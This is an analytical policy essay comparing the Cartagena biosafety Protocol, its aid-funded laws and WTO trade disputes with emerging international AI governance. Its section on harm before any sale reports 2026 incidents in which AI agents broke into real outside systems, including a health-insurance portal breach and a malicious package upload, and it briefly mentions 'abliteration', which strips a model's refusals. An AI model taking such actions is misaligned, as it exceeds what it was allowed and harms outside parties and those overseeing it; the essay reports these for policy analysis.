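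Risk assessment is the easiest part to transfer. The Protocol's assessors look at local conditions, and just before the Bridgetown summit the UN panel similarly urged countries to test AI systems in their own languages, because models can be less safe in many of them. Other dangers vary less by country. A model that can help someone write malicious software can do so in Nairobi or Oslo, so a few well-equipped institutes could test for this for everyone. AI evaluators also have no good equivalent of the unmodified plant, which biosafety assessors use as a baseline under Annex III. They can compare a model with its predecessor, but then each of a series of small increases in risk could look acceptable.

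The repository promised in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) would hold test methods, risk assessments and results. It resembles the Biosafety Clearing-House, but signatories agreed to publish only "non-sensitive findings" and can decide for themselves what is sensitive. Under the Protocol, the summary of a risk assessment is always public.

Poorer countries need help with AI for much the same reason Uganda gave in Montreal in 2000. Gill said high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Besides the fund, participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI models. In their summary of the July Dialogue, the chairs called for the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally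 published*.

Liability is as unsettled as it was for biosafety in 2000. In Paris, governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed with an interviewer that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. No international rule requires that yet. The EU has gone further on compliance than the Protocol, which has no fines, but EU fines apply only to companies that sell in the EU.

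### A model served from abroad

Most people use frontier models over a network. The model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests and receive answers. Suppose a Californian company wants to sell such a service to a bank in Barbados, and Barbados has a right of advance informed agreement over AI models.

The closest equivalent to the first shipment that triggers the procedure would be the company's decision to open accounts for Barbadian customers. The company could notify the government and wait for a response, since it can recognise these customers from billing details and network addresses, and AI companies already decline to serve some countries.

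The authority would then have to assess the model. A laboratory can test a sample of seed for the inserted gene, and the rest of the consignment should contain the same gene. If a model runs on the company's servers, the authority could send it questions but would need the company's agreement to inspect its workings. The company could also change the model the next day and keep the same name. AI companies often replace their models within months, so after 270 days the authority might approve a product that was no longer on sale. It could require a new application for every update, or it could approve the developer's testing procedures instead of each model. Approving the procedures is more practical, but it abandons the Protocol's case-by-case method.

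If Barbados refused, it could forbid its banks to buy the service. Private users could still reach the service by hiding their location, but control over banks, hospitals and ministries would cover much of what a government worries about.

Withdrawing consent would work better for AI than it does for crops, because a company can close an account within minutes, while nobody can recall maize pollen from a neighbour's field. Mottley wants a government's power to cut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". A large market can insist on such a term more easily than a small one, since a company might leave Barbados, where it earns little revenue, but would be more reluctant to leave the EU. Macron suggested that agreement to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of market access. If several large markets adopted that rule, smaller countries might benefit too.

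### An open-weight release

For an open-weight model, the procedure fails at the first step. The developer uploads a file to a public site and people in dozens of countries copy it within hours, so no company exports it to a particular country. To comply with advance informed agreement, the developer would have to notify every government before publication and wait for all of them to reply. Because silence does not count as consent, a single government could block the release worldwide by not replying. Countries with open-weight developers would be unlikely to accept such a rule.

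The Protocol's lighter procedure for grain seems more suitable. A country that approved a model for release would post its decision and the risk assessment in a shared database within fifteen days, and other countries would decide what to do. Fifteen days is short compared with the time it takes to grow and ship maize, but copies of a published model file would reach other countries before the notice did.

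Regulators can study an open-weight model's file for as long as they like and confirm that another copy is identical. But users can modify their copies. The Paris Call mentions "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers acknowledged this risk in Paris but didn't promise any specific step against it. A country may therefore approve one model while its residents use a more dangerous version. Seed can also change and multiply outside anyone's control, since farmers save and cross it, but that takes at least a growing season.

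After a developer publishes a model, a government can still regulate what its banks and hospitals use and watch the data centres that run the largest models. A rule to prevent the model file from spreading has to apply before publication, in the developer's own country. The Protocol offers little guidance on such a rule because it leaves an exporting country free to decide what its own farmers may grow. The pre-deployment testing that Norway and Finland want would come early enough. Hosting sites could also help, and Hugging Face, the best-known, signed the Paris Call. However, a developer could avoid its checks by publishing elsewhere.

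### Harm before any sale

Advance informed agreement protects a country well when an import would cause harm inside that country. Insecticidal maize threatens moths near the fields where farmers plant it, so keeping out the seed mostly keeps out the risk. But AI can harm a country that has not imported it, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach could have happened even if Australia had refused every OpenAI product. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents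 misbehaving by mid-October.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

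These cases are good evidence that developers can lose control of an agent before they sell it, and that a foreign public may bear the consequences. They are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, since the known damage was small. Most of the details come from the companies themselves, so the true number of incidents may be higher. Broader counts are also inconclusive. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite figures showing that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It relies on news reports, so part of the rise reflects growing press interest, and the incidents it records range from privacy violations to security failures.

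Governments had less evidence than this when they adopted the Protocol. In a 1999 laboratory study, John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported that more monarch caterpillars died after eating leaves dusted with pollen from insecticidal maize, but nobody had shown serious damage to wild populations. The lack of an AI disaster is therefore a poor reason to rule out a treaty. The 2026 incidents have already influenced diplomacy. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal, published within two weeks of Anthropic's last disclosure of these break-ins, cites AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". So far, the incidents have led to declarations but not to binding international rules.

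Article 17 of the Protocol fits these incidents better than the import procedure does. A state that learns of an accidental release must immediately notify any country the organism may reach, if it is likely to do significant harm there, and must consult that country on a response. The duty covers leaks from laboratories as well as from fields. The Paris signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, but they did not set a deadline or agree who must tell whom. A rule modelled on Article 17 would also need AI companies to report incidents to their governments, because a government can't pass on what it hasn't been told.

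Existing law may also fail to cover the testing stage. The Protocol exempts organisms bound for contained laboratories from advance informed agreement, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both exemptions assume that containment works. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act's exemption covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, which may soon settle whether the exemption applies.

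### Few developers and military value

The Protocol could come into force without the largest exporter because importing countries applied it at their own borders. An agreement on testing or publication would have to operate where companies develop the models, mostly in the United States and China. Leaving out either country would exempt many of the most capable models, however many others joined. Inspection would be easier for AI, though, because inspectors would have to visit only a few companies and their data centres, whereas modified crops grow on millions of farms.

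AI's military value makes it harder to gain access for those inspectors. The UN panel, the Dialogue, the Council of Europe convention and the AI Act all exclude military AI, as did the discussions in Bridgetown. Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair them or an army exploit them, so limiting a civilian model also limits a military capability.

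Arms control is a better guide to verification, and its record is mixed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear facilities and report violations to the Security Council, and it reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one proposal to verify compliance with that convention, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI companies guard their models and training methods at least as closely, so an AI treaty with serious inspections would probably meet the same objection.

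## How precautionary rules spread through aid, training and export fears

Most parties to the Protocol have no biotechnology industry. By early 2016, 122 of the 170 parties had posted no decisions on modified organisms to the Biosafety Clearing-House, yet most developing countries had at least drafted a national biosafety framework. They did so partly because the treaty required it and partly because foreign donors paid for the drafting. Some also feared that European customers would stop buying their crops if modified varieties entered the country. The UN, China and the United States now offer many of the same governments help with AI, and the biosafety record is good evidence of what such help is likely to produce.

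### The duty to legislate

Article 2 requires each party to take the legal and administrative measures needed to implement the Protocol. Article 22 requires parties to cooperate on capacity-building, including training in risk assessment and risk management, and to take full account of poorer countries' need for money and technology. It doesn't specify how much anyone must pay. Under Article 28, the money comes through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that is financed mostly by rich governments and already served the parent Convention.

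The duty alone would probably have produced few laws. In its *Evaluation of GEF's Support to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2005), the GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation compared the Protocol with CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. About thirty years after that treaty's adoption, only 41% of its parties fully met its legislative requirements. African governments were also slow to pass biosafety laws. In *Africa too Slow on Biosafety Legislation*, a newsletter item from ISAAA, which promotes modified crops, Francis Nang'ayo of the African Agricultural Technology Foundation wonders why states that had ratified the Protocol were so reluctant to pass the laws it called for.

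The duty was also less demanding than many of the laws that followed. A party with few scientists could adopt the Protocol's own decision procedure as an interim measure and rely on the Clearing-House for risk assessments. To explain why poor countries wrote much more demanding laws, we have to look at who paid for the drafting and on what terms.

### Donors pay for the drafting

The GEF began helping countries with their biosafety frameworks before the treaty existed. Kinderlerer, of the University of Sheffield, evaluated its pilot project in late 1999 and listed 18 countries that had received help, including Kenya, Malawi and Zambia. In June 2001 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started a far larger project with GEF money. *UN project launched to enable developing world to import GM*, a report in the trade publication Just Food, presented the project as a way of opening markets. The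 project's manager, Christopher Briggs, said in the report that a country with a framework would know what to do when it imported genetically modified foods.

The plan was for each country to appoint a coordinator and a committee, then spend six months surveying its laws and expertise, six months analysing the gaps and consulting people, and six months writing a draft. Risoli and Niggebrügge (2016), in *Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"*, count 123 participating countries and a budget of $46.3 million, of which the GEF supplied $33.9 million. All 123 countries produced a framework, against a target of 100. In a sample of 37 countries, the work took just over three years on average instead of the planned 18 months. Managing the project cost about $11 million, nearly three times the original estimate. The average country spent only about $137,000,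 and the evaluators found no direct relation between how much a country spent and how good its framework was.

The money also encouraged ratification. A country outside the Protocol could join the project only if it declared in writing that it intended to ratify. By late 2005, 26 of the 31 such countries that had finished their frameworks had ratified, compared with four of the seven still working on them. Governments that were keen to ratify had more reason to finish, which must explain some of this difference. But some coordinators told the GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation that they had spent a good deal of project time urging officials to ratify, so the grants probably led some countries to ratify sooner.

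The office also examined the draft legislation of 17 countries. Nine of them had little experience with modified organisms, and all nine drafted comprehensive laws that called for more than one committee, with at least one made up of specialist scientists. Many of these drafts required monthly meetings. Of the eight more experienced countries, five adjusted or connected the laws they already had.

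Project teams generally believed that they had to produce legislation to complete their projects, although the GEF had not required it. UNEP's guidance also presented its advice as steps towards a comprehensive law, and some agencies may have welcomed a larger remit. The evaluators warned of "paper compliance", where a law exists but nobody carries it out. If the government cannot find scientists for the committee, the committee cannot approve anything, and the crop stays out because the Protocol does not treat silence as consent.

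The projects also tended to put environment ministries in charge. These ministries were usually their governments' contacts for the Convention already, and Risoli and Niggebrügge found that a country with a single biosafety authority typically chose its environment ministry. Agriculture ministries often had more money and staff and had worked with biotechnology for longer. Supporters of modified crops complain that environment ministries apply precaution too readily. The choice of ministry plausibly affected later decisions more than the wording of the laws did, although neither evaluation tested this.

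### Laws, skills and decisions

Some of the drafts took effect, for example in Mozambique in 2007, Senegal in 2009 and Ghana in 2011. In Laos the process took about ten years. Of the 37 sampled countries, 11 reported a complete set of rules and 15 a partial set. Risoli and Niggebrügge judged that 25–30% of all the countries had moved fairly steadily towards a working system, while a similar share had taken no substantial step after the draft. Senegal's law did not allow any use of biotechnology, so the country had to start revising it.

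Training reached many people but was rarely thorough. Nearly 1,300 people attended 17 regional workshops, which lasted about four days on average. The GEF's evaluators had concluded in 2005 that short courses raised awareness but did very little to make regulators confident enough to make decisions. Ten years later, only six of the 37 countries reported that their authorities had adequate capacity.

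Officials also lost skills, or never fully acquired them, because they had no cases to work on. Mongolia had handled no applications, so the people who had studied risk assessment knew it only in theory. Mauritius was losing the capacity it had built through training while its regulations were still not fully approved. Bhutan's laboratory struggled to buy materials for detecting modified organisms because its orders were too small to interest suppliers. Eight sampled countries that claimed to have a full or partial framework had set aside no budget to run it.

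More grants followed. One project, which UNEP puts at $14.9 million, helped 112 countries use the Clearing-House. UNEP (2012) describes others that tried to turn 15 countries' drafts into working systems. The GEF gave UNEP a total of about $106 million for biosafety between 2001 and 2015. The GEF's biosafety allocation then fell from about $75 million in one multi-year funding period to about $30 million two periods later.

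Few of the new authorities have had much to decide. Only 28 of the 147 parties eligible for GEF money had posted a decision, and ten of them accounted for 93% of the total. These records are incomplete, since Burkina Faso had approved modified cotton, which its farmers grew on about 454,000 hectares, without posting the decision. Still, only 13 of the 37 sampled countries had ever received an application to release a modified organism. Of the eleven that had made a decision, six approved and five refused or asked for more information. Donor-funded laws do not appear to have led to many refusals, because most of the new authorities had received no applications, though the laws may have discouraged some companies from applying.

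Regulators who did make decisions relied heavily on other people's work. Officials in Honduras and Kenya told the evaluators that they could not produce better risk assessments than the ones they received from applicants or from earlier decisions abroad.

### The African Model Law and American training

African governments also had their own template. In 2001 the Organisation of African Unity, the predecessor of the African Union, endorsed a Model Law on Safety in Biotechnology. Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, the Ethiopian official who had spoken for the Like-Minded Group in the Protocol negotiations, was the leading figure behind it. The Model Law goes further than the Protocol by also covering products made from modified organisms, requiring labels, and making whoever introduces an organism liable for damage even without proof of fault.

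IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009), an international assessment of farming research, notes that countries without biosafety laws were encouraged to use the Model Law, and that critics thought it could not be implemented as written. The preamble of the revised draft, in Ritimo's *African model law on safety in biotechnology* (2007), acknowledges that biotechnology could improve human wellbeing but still invokes precaution. Liability without fault was especially contentious among people who wanted genetically modified crops. ISAAA's *Tanzanian Scientist Calls for Review of Country's Biosafety Law* reports that the cotton industry was divided over whether to remove such a clause from Tanzania's rules.

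The United States also trained regulators, though it had not joined the Protocol. Its aid agency, USAID, ran the Program for Biosafety Systems in countries including Uganda and Kenya, and a separate programme in South Asia. The GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation found that other donors often worked with the same local institutions as the GEF and coordinated poorly with one another. From 1999 to 2005, donors and recipient governments allocated about $157 million to biosafety capacity-building. The GEF's grants and the governments' own contributions made up about 55% of this, and the other funders included Canada, Sweden, Germany and Norway.

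American companies owned many of the crops that needed approval, so the United States had an interest in regulators being able to reach decisions. Recipients could accept help from more than one donor. Kenya, which passed its biosafety law in 2009, had taken part in both GEF and USAID programmes.

### Zambia refuses modified maize

In 2002, floods and then drought left southern Africa short of food. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, raised its estimate of people in dire need from 12.8 million to 14.4 million (Mantell 2002). *Feeding the famine?* (Zerbe 2004) puts the number affected in Zambia at 2.9 million, about a quarter of the population. The United States provided half the food aid the region needed. Its shipments included modified maize because American suppliers did not separate it from other grain.

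The Protocol was not yet in force, and Zambia still had no biosafety regulations despite taking part in the GEF's pilot project. President Levy Mwanawasa's government called a national meeting in Lusaka on 12 August. Third World Network's *GM food aid*, a sympathetic account, records that farmers, churches, traditional leaders and opposition politicians took part and strongly recommended refusing the maize. Times Higher Education's *Debate is 'suppressed' as Zambia turns down GM food* (2002) reports that nearly everyone spoke against it. Two University of Zambia scientists took the other side, and a row over academic freedom followed.

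According to GMWatch's *ISIS on the GM food aid crisis*, the government then sent scientists and economists, led by Wilson Mwenya of the National Science and Technology Council, to laboratories and regulators in South Africa, Europe and the United States. They concluded that the maize was likely to erode the diversity of local varieties, and that questions about toxicity, allergies and antibiotic resistance remained open. They also warned of damage to exports. Malido (2003), in *Govt Should Maintain Stand On GMO's*, reports that they recommended that the government keep refusing the maize as a precaution. On 29 October, BBC News' *Famine-hit Zambia rejects GM food aid* (2002) reported the government's final decision to turn the maize down.

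The health case was weak. The Zambian report claimed that modified organisms could weaken the immunity of people in poor health, but a team from the Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc, reached sharply different findings, according to Sithole. In *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK*, a news story reprinted by GMWatch, the Zambian molecular biologist Luke Mumba traces the fears to a 1999 policy paper from the British Medical Association. The paper raised the possibility of allergies and of resistance genes spreading to bacteria, but no evidence had confirmed either. Zambia's defenders fairly replied that Americans' experience of eating modified maize might not apply to people with a different diet and worse health. Zambian scientists also admitted that they lacked the expertise to judge the food's safety and the resources to monitor it.

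The mission may have had little effect. James Morris, head of the World Food Programme, told journalists that he had asked President Mwanawasa whether the final report would differ from the interim one. According to Mantell, Mwanawasa replied, "probably not".

The export fear was more concrete. Some farmers would have planted some of their relief grain, and pollen from those plants could have reached the baby corn and organic crops that Zambia sold to Europe, or ended up in Zambian honey. European governments had stopped approving new modified crops, and shoppers there did not want them. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg later wrote that British supermarkets had warned a Lusaka vegetable company that it could lose its organic baby-corn sales if the aid came in.

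Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe accepted the maize on condition that it was milled, which removes most of this danger. Sithole says Lesotho and Swaziland also set this condition, but Zerbe says Lesotho dropped its request for milling and Swaziland raised no objection. The United States opposed milling the grain before distribution because of the cost. Zambia refused even milled maize, so fear of stray pollen cannot fully explain its decision. Doubts about health must also have mattered, unless the government thought European buyers would react to any modified grain.

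American officials accused Zambia and its supporters of letting people starve. Tony Hall, an American ambassador to the UN food agencies, called the refusal a crime against humanity, and an unnamed State Department official said that "beggars can't be choosers". Whether the refusal would cause starvation depended on whether other food could arrive in time. The government turned away about 35,000 tonnes, roughly a sixth of the 224,000 tonnes that Zambia was thought to need. By early October, 12,000 tonnes of unmodified maize had begun to arrive, and the World Food Programme was seeking another 16,000. Greenpeace pointed to 1.16 million tonnes of unmodified maize in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and South Africa, while the State Department said the world did not have enough to spare.

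These figures suggest that donors could replace the shipment, but not that the replacement reached every hungry district in time. Neither side produced a count of deaths caused by the refusal, so both the most serious accusations and the claim that it did no harm are unproven. Zambia's choice was also easier because its neighbours did not copy it, and Zimbabwe alone needed 486,000 tonnes.

Zambia remained cautious for years. Nkonde describes a later dispute in which 30 organisations accused the biosafety authority of trying to end the country's "no GMO status".

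### Who exported precaution

In *Starved for Science* (2008), Paarlberg argues that Europeans used aid, campaign groups and their buying power to spread their caution about genetically modified crops to Africa. Zerbe makes nearly the opposite charge, that American food aid was meant to promote biotechnology and isolate Europe. But American food aid normally came from American farms, so modified maize could end up in it without any such plan. The United States' refusal to send cash instead is better evidence for Zerbe's view, though it had long preferred to give grain.

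The history of the negotiations counts against Paarlberg's argument. In 1999, before UNEP's large project existed, developing countries wanted tougher rules on grain and liability than the European Union did. African governments then endorsed a Model Law stricter than the treaty. In Zambia, almost everyone at the national meeting opposed the maize. European governments told the visiting Zambian scientists that countries receiving food aid should decide for themselves, according to Xinhua's *European nations back Zambia's stand on GM food* (2003). That advice suited European policy, but it wasn't an instruction to refuse the maize.

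The GEF Evaluation Office (2006) also concluded that the fund's support had been neutral. This is only partly reassuring, because the office reports to the GEF's own governing council and its evidence concerned matters such as who could speak at workshops and whether the guidance matched the Protocol. UNEP could be neutral about modified crops and still leave a small country with a law that required two expert committees.

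Importing governments probably already wanted the right to refuse modified crops, and donors gave them procedures that made refusal the default where staff were scarce. Europe's strongest influence came through its shoppers and didn't depend on aid. Africa might not have grown many more modified crops without the donor-funded laws, because companies want a valid permit before they sell seed, and Zambia kept modified maize out without a biosafety law.

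### AI capacity-building in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for his proposed AI fund, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. This is almost thirty times what the GEF gave UNEP for biosafety over fifteen years. But contributions would be voluntary, and no worldwide AI treaty has an equivalent of Article 22.

China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024. Later that year, China and Zambia launched a group of like-minded countries at the UN. China has also offered workshops for people from developing countries. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which poor countries can run without paying for a licence.

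The United States mainly offers to sell other countries its AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, with help from federal lenders. The order's stated purpose is for other countries to adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology.

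UNEP paid governments to write laws about a technology that most of them did not have. AI assistance in 2026 mostly supplies the technology itself, or the skills and computing to use it. A ministry that buys an AI package also gets the supplier's security settings, safety tests and terms of use, without any vote in parliament. Assistance will therefore probably spread rules again, but more often as product features than as statutes. Those rules will also be less durable, because the ministry may drop them when it changes supplier.

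The closest counterpart to the framework projects is a readiness assessment run by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. UNESCO has used a standard method to help dozens of governments review their AI laws and institutions, and the European Commission has paid for some of this work in poorer countries. The biosafety record suggests that consultants with a template and a deadline tend to recommend a full set of new institutions, which a country with only a few AI specialists may not be able to staff.

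Fear of losing European buyers should matter less for AI. Modified maize in one field could contaminate the export crop in the next, but a bank's chatbot does not affect other companies' exports. A company can follow the AI Act for its European sales without its government applying the same rules at home. Countries without an AI industry have more reason to worry about losing suppliers, since the United States can withhold advanced chips. Some may well adopt American rules on securing data centres to keep a trading partner they cannot easily replace, as Zambia did when it protected its baby corn.

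Training in AI evaluation has a better chance of lasting than the biosafety workshops did, because the trainees would have something to evaluate. People already use AI models in nearly every country, whereas Mongolia's biosafety assessors never saw an application. In 2025 Kenya joined government institutes from richer countries in testing models in ten languages, including Swahili, and that work is much closer to the real job than a four-day course. But the skills go out of date quickly, since tests designed for a chatbot reveal little about an agent that can act on other people's computers. A ministry that trains a good evaluator may also soon lose that person to a company that pays several times as much.

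Donors can also leave. In July 2025 the United States closed USAID, which had trained biosafety regulators in Africa and Asia. Biosafety authorities gained the most experience in countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines, where companies kept sending them applications. A forecaster should therefore look less at how many officials an AI programme trains than at whether the government has a budget for testing and a regular reason to test, such as a rule that ministries must test a model before buying it.

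## Trade disputes over precaution in Europe and Mexico

A government that keeps out a modified crop can comply with the Protocol and still break trade law. Exporting countries have won two major cases over such restrictions, against the European Union at the World Trade Organization and against Mexico under the North American trade agreement. Even so, European farmers plant few modified crops, and Mexico has since added a ban on growing modified maize to its constitution. The United States now also uses trade pressure against foreign digital and AI rules, mostly by threatening tariffs rather than bringing cases.

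### The SPS Agreement and the Protocol

The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement, 1994) binds all WTO members. It covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as pests, diseases and contaminated food. Article 5.1 requires a government to base these measures on a risk assessment, and Article 2.2 forbids it to maintain them "without sufficient scientific evidence". A government may aim for more safety than international standards provide, but it may not restrict trade more than that requires. It must also complete its approval procedures without undue delay.

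Under Article 5.7, a government may adopt a provisional measure based on what it does know when the evidence is insufficient. It must then look for the missing evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

The Protocol and the SPS Agreement both require a risk assessment, but they differ on what happens when doubts remain. Under the Protocol, a precautionary refusal can stand until the exporter asks for a review, whereas Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement makes the importing government responsible for resolving the doubt. A crop stays out under the Protocol while an application goes unanswered, but under the SPS Agreement the failure to answer can itself be a violation. The SPS Agreement also lists the economic factors a government should weigh when it assesses risks to plants and animals, such as harvests lost to a new pest, but the list does not include harm to traditional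 farming communities.

A government could satisfy both treaties if it assessed each crop, decided on time and kept its refusals under review. The treaties therefore conflict most for governments that lack the staff to make these decisions or would prefer not to make them.

### The European approval freeze

In the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a genetically modified crop in the EU applied to one member state. If others objected, scientific committees gave advice and the member states voted on the application. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified products. Approvals stopped, although no law had suspended them.

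The United States and Canada began WTO proceedings on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. They complained about the freeze, delays to particular products, and bans that individual countries had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. In its submission, the United States also blamed the freeze for contributing to restrictions in developing countries, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Zambia had turned down American maize about six months before the complaint.

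The EU categorically denied that a freeze existed. In September 2006, a WTO panel found that one had lasted from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel (WTO, 2006). The panel also found that the freeze had caused undue delay, and that 24 of the 27 product applications in the case had been unduly delayed.

The panel rejected the broader claim that the freeze broke the rule on risk assessment. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, the panel reasoned that the freeze affected how the EU ran its procedures and was not itself a health or plant-safety measure, because the EU had not applied it to achieve its chosen level of protection. On this part of the case, the EU lost for failing to decide, and the panel did not rule that European caution was unscientific. A reasoned refusal might have been easier to defend, but European governments would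 have struggled to write one because the EU's own scientific committees had supported many of the crops.

The panel ruled against the national bans for a different reason. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had imposed nine bans, which the EU defended as provisional measures under Article 5.7. The panel held that Article 5.7 did not apply because there was enough evidence to carry out a risk assessment. The governments therefore needed risk assessments that supported their bans, but nothing they offered met the definition of one.

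This reading makes Article 5.7 much narrower than the Protocol's precaution clauses. It applies only when a government has too little evidence to assess a crop at all. If scientists can complete an assessment but remain unsure of the answer, the government has to justify its measure under the ordinary rules. The panel accepted that uncertainty within an assessment could support a stricter measure, but the government has to do the assessment first.

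### Why the panel set the Protocol aside

The EU argued that the panel should interpret the SPS Agreement in light of the Protocol and the Convention on Biological Diversity. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the usual rules for interpreting treaties, requires interpreters to consider other rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The EU's argument therefore depended on who counted as "the parties".

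In *European Communities* (2006), the WTO panel took the phrase to mean all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, and so every WTO member. The United States had signed but not ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, and had not signed the Protocol. Argentina and Canada had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. The panel therefore had no duty to consider either treaty. It added that a sovereign state would hardly agree to let rules it had chosen not to accept change the meaning of a treaty it had joined.

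The EU also cited an earlier case about shrimp, in which the WTO's Appellate Body had referred to treaties that did not bind every party to the dispute. The panel replied that it could consult such treaties for the ordinary meaning of a word, as it might use a dictionary, but did not have to rely on them.

The panel was right to worry about binding countries to treaties they had rejected. But the WTO had about 150 members in 2006, and on this reading a panel has no duty to consider an environmental treaty if even one member has not joined it. The panel took no position on disputes in which all the governments involved had joined the other treaty and wanted the panel to consider it.

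An AI safety treaty without the United States would face the same difficulty if the US government challenged a member's import restrictions at the WTO. Later panels do not have to follow the 2006 panel's reasoning, but members would be unwise to count on a different result. They would do better to write national laws they could defend under trade law alone.

The panel also declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of international law, finding the question unsettled and unnecessary to the case. The United States had argued that precaution was merely an "approach", since without an agreed definition states could not know what it required. The EU had cited treaties and national laws that used it. The panel did not rule on whether modified crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before their sale.

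Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, call the case a harder test of the WTO's dispute system than any before it, partly because of ethical sensitivities about food. The panel did not rule on the largest questions, and so avoided telling Europeans they had to accept modified food. This probably made the ruling easier for the EU to tolerate, but it also meant the exporters won less than the list of violations suggests.

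### European approvals and planting after the ruling

The EU started approving modified products again in May 2004, with an insect-resistant sweetcorn, more than two years before the panel reported. By then the EU had passed the new rules on labelling and tracing that the five governments had demanded. The lawsuit may have led the EU to act sooner, but the ruling can't have caused approvals to resume.

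The WTO adopted the panel's findings in November 2006 and the EU promised to comply. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US Trade Representative's record of the dispute, the EU's deadline to comply passed in January 2008, and within a week the United States asked for permission to retaliate. The EU objected and the dispute went to arbitration, which the two sides agreed to suspend in February. The record still lists the case as pending. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks with the EU about biotechnology.

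The EU told a WTO meeting in December 2010 that it had authorised 34 genetically modified products since the panel's creation (WTO 2010). The United States replied that the EU had approved nothing since August. Both statements could be true, because approvals were often slow and came in batches. Member states repeatedly failed to reach the required majority for or against a product, which left the European Commission to approve it.

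Nearly all these approvals were for imports. European livestock farmers buy large amounts of soya from North and South America, most of it genetically modified, and the labels on the resulting meat and milk do not mention it. The approvals were therefore commercially valuable to the exporters.

Planting hardly changed. The main modified crop on European farms has been MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the freeze. Its area reached about 148,000 hectares in 2013, nearly all of it in Spain, and had fallen to about 112,000 by 2019. France banned it in 2008 and Germany in 2009, both after the WTO ruling. In March 2009 a large majority of member states voted down the Commission's attempt to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans.

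In 2010 the EU approved a second crop for planting, Amflora, a potato with altered starch for industrial use. Its developer, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe two years later because too many farmers, consumers and politicians there opposed the technology. The EU's General Court then annulled the approval over a procedural error.

A 2015 EU law let member states ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wallonia, had used it by that autumn. The law did not let them ban imports, so they could address voters' main concern, which was cultivation, without disrupting the exporting countries' main trade. Those countries did not bring a new WTO case over it.

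Politics explains only part of this. MON810 protects maize against a stem-boring caterpillar that does serious damage in parts of Spain but matters less further north, so some farmers would not have bought the seed anyway. But governments would have had little reason to ban it if they had expected farmers not to buy it.

### Mexico's limits on modified maize

Farmers first domesticated maize in Mexico, where many still grow traditional varieties. The country effectively barred planting genetically modified maize in 1998, apart from some later trials, and a court ruling has kept it out of Mexican fields since 2013. Mexico still imported large quantities of American maize, mostly yellow grain for livestock, while growing most of the white maize used in tortillas.

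Mexico's President Andrés Manuel López Obrador signed a decree on 31 December 2020 that required agencies to stop issuing permits for genetically modified maize seed and to end the use of modified maize in people's food by the end of January 2024. The decree did not define food clearly, and American exporters feared that it might include meat from animals that had eaten the maize. A new decree in February 2023 replaced this one and immediately banned modified maize in dough and tortillas. It also required agencies to replace modified maize gradually in other foods and in animal feed, but set no deadline for doing so.

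In August 2023 the United States took Mexico to a panel under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), whose chapter on health and plant-safety measures is similar to the SPS Agreement. The United States challenged the tortilla ban and the instruction to phase out other uses, but not the planting restrictions.

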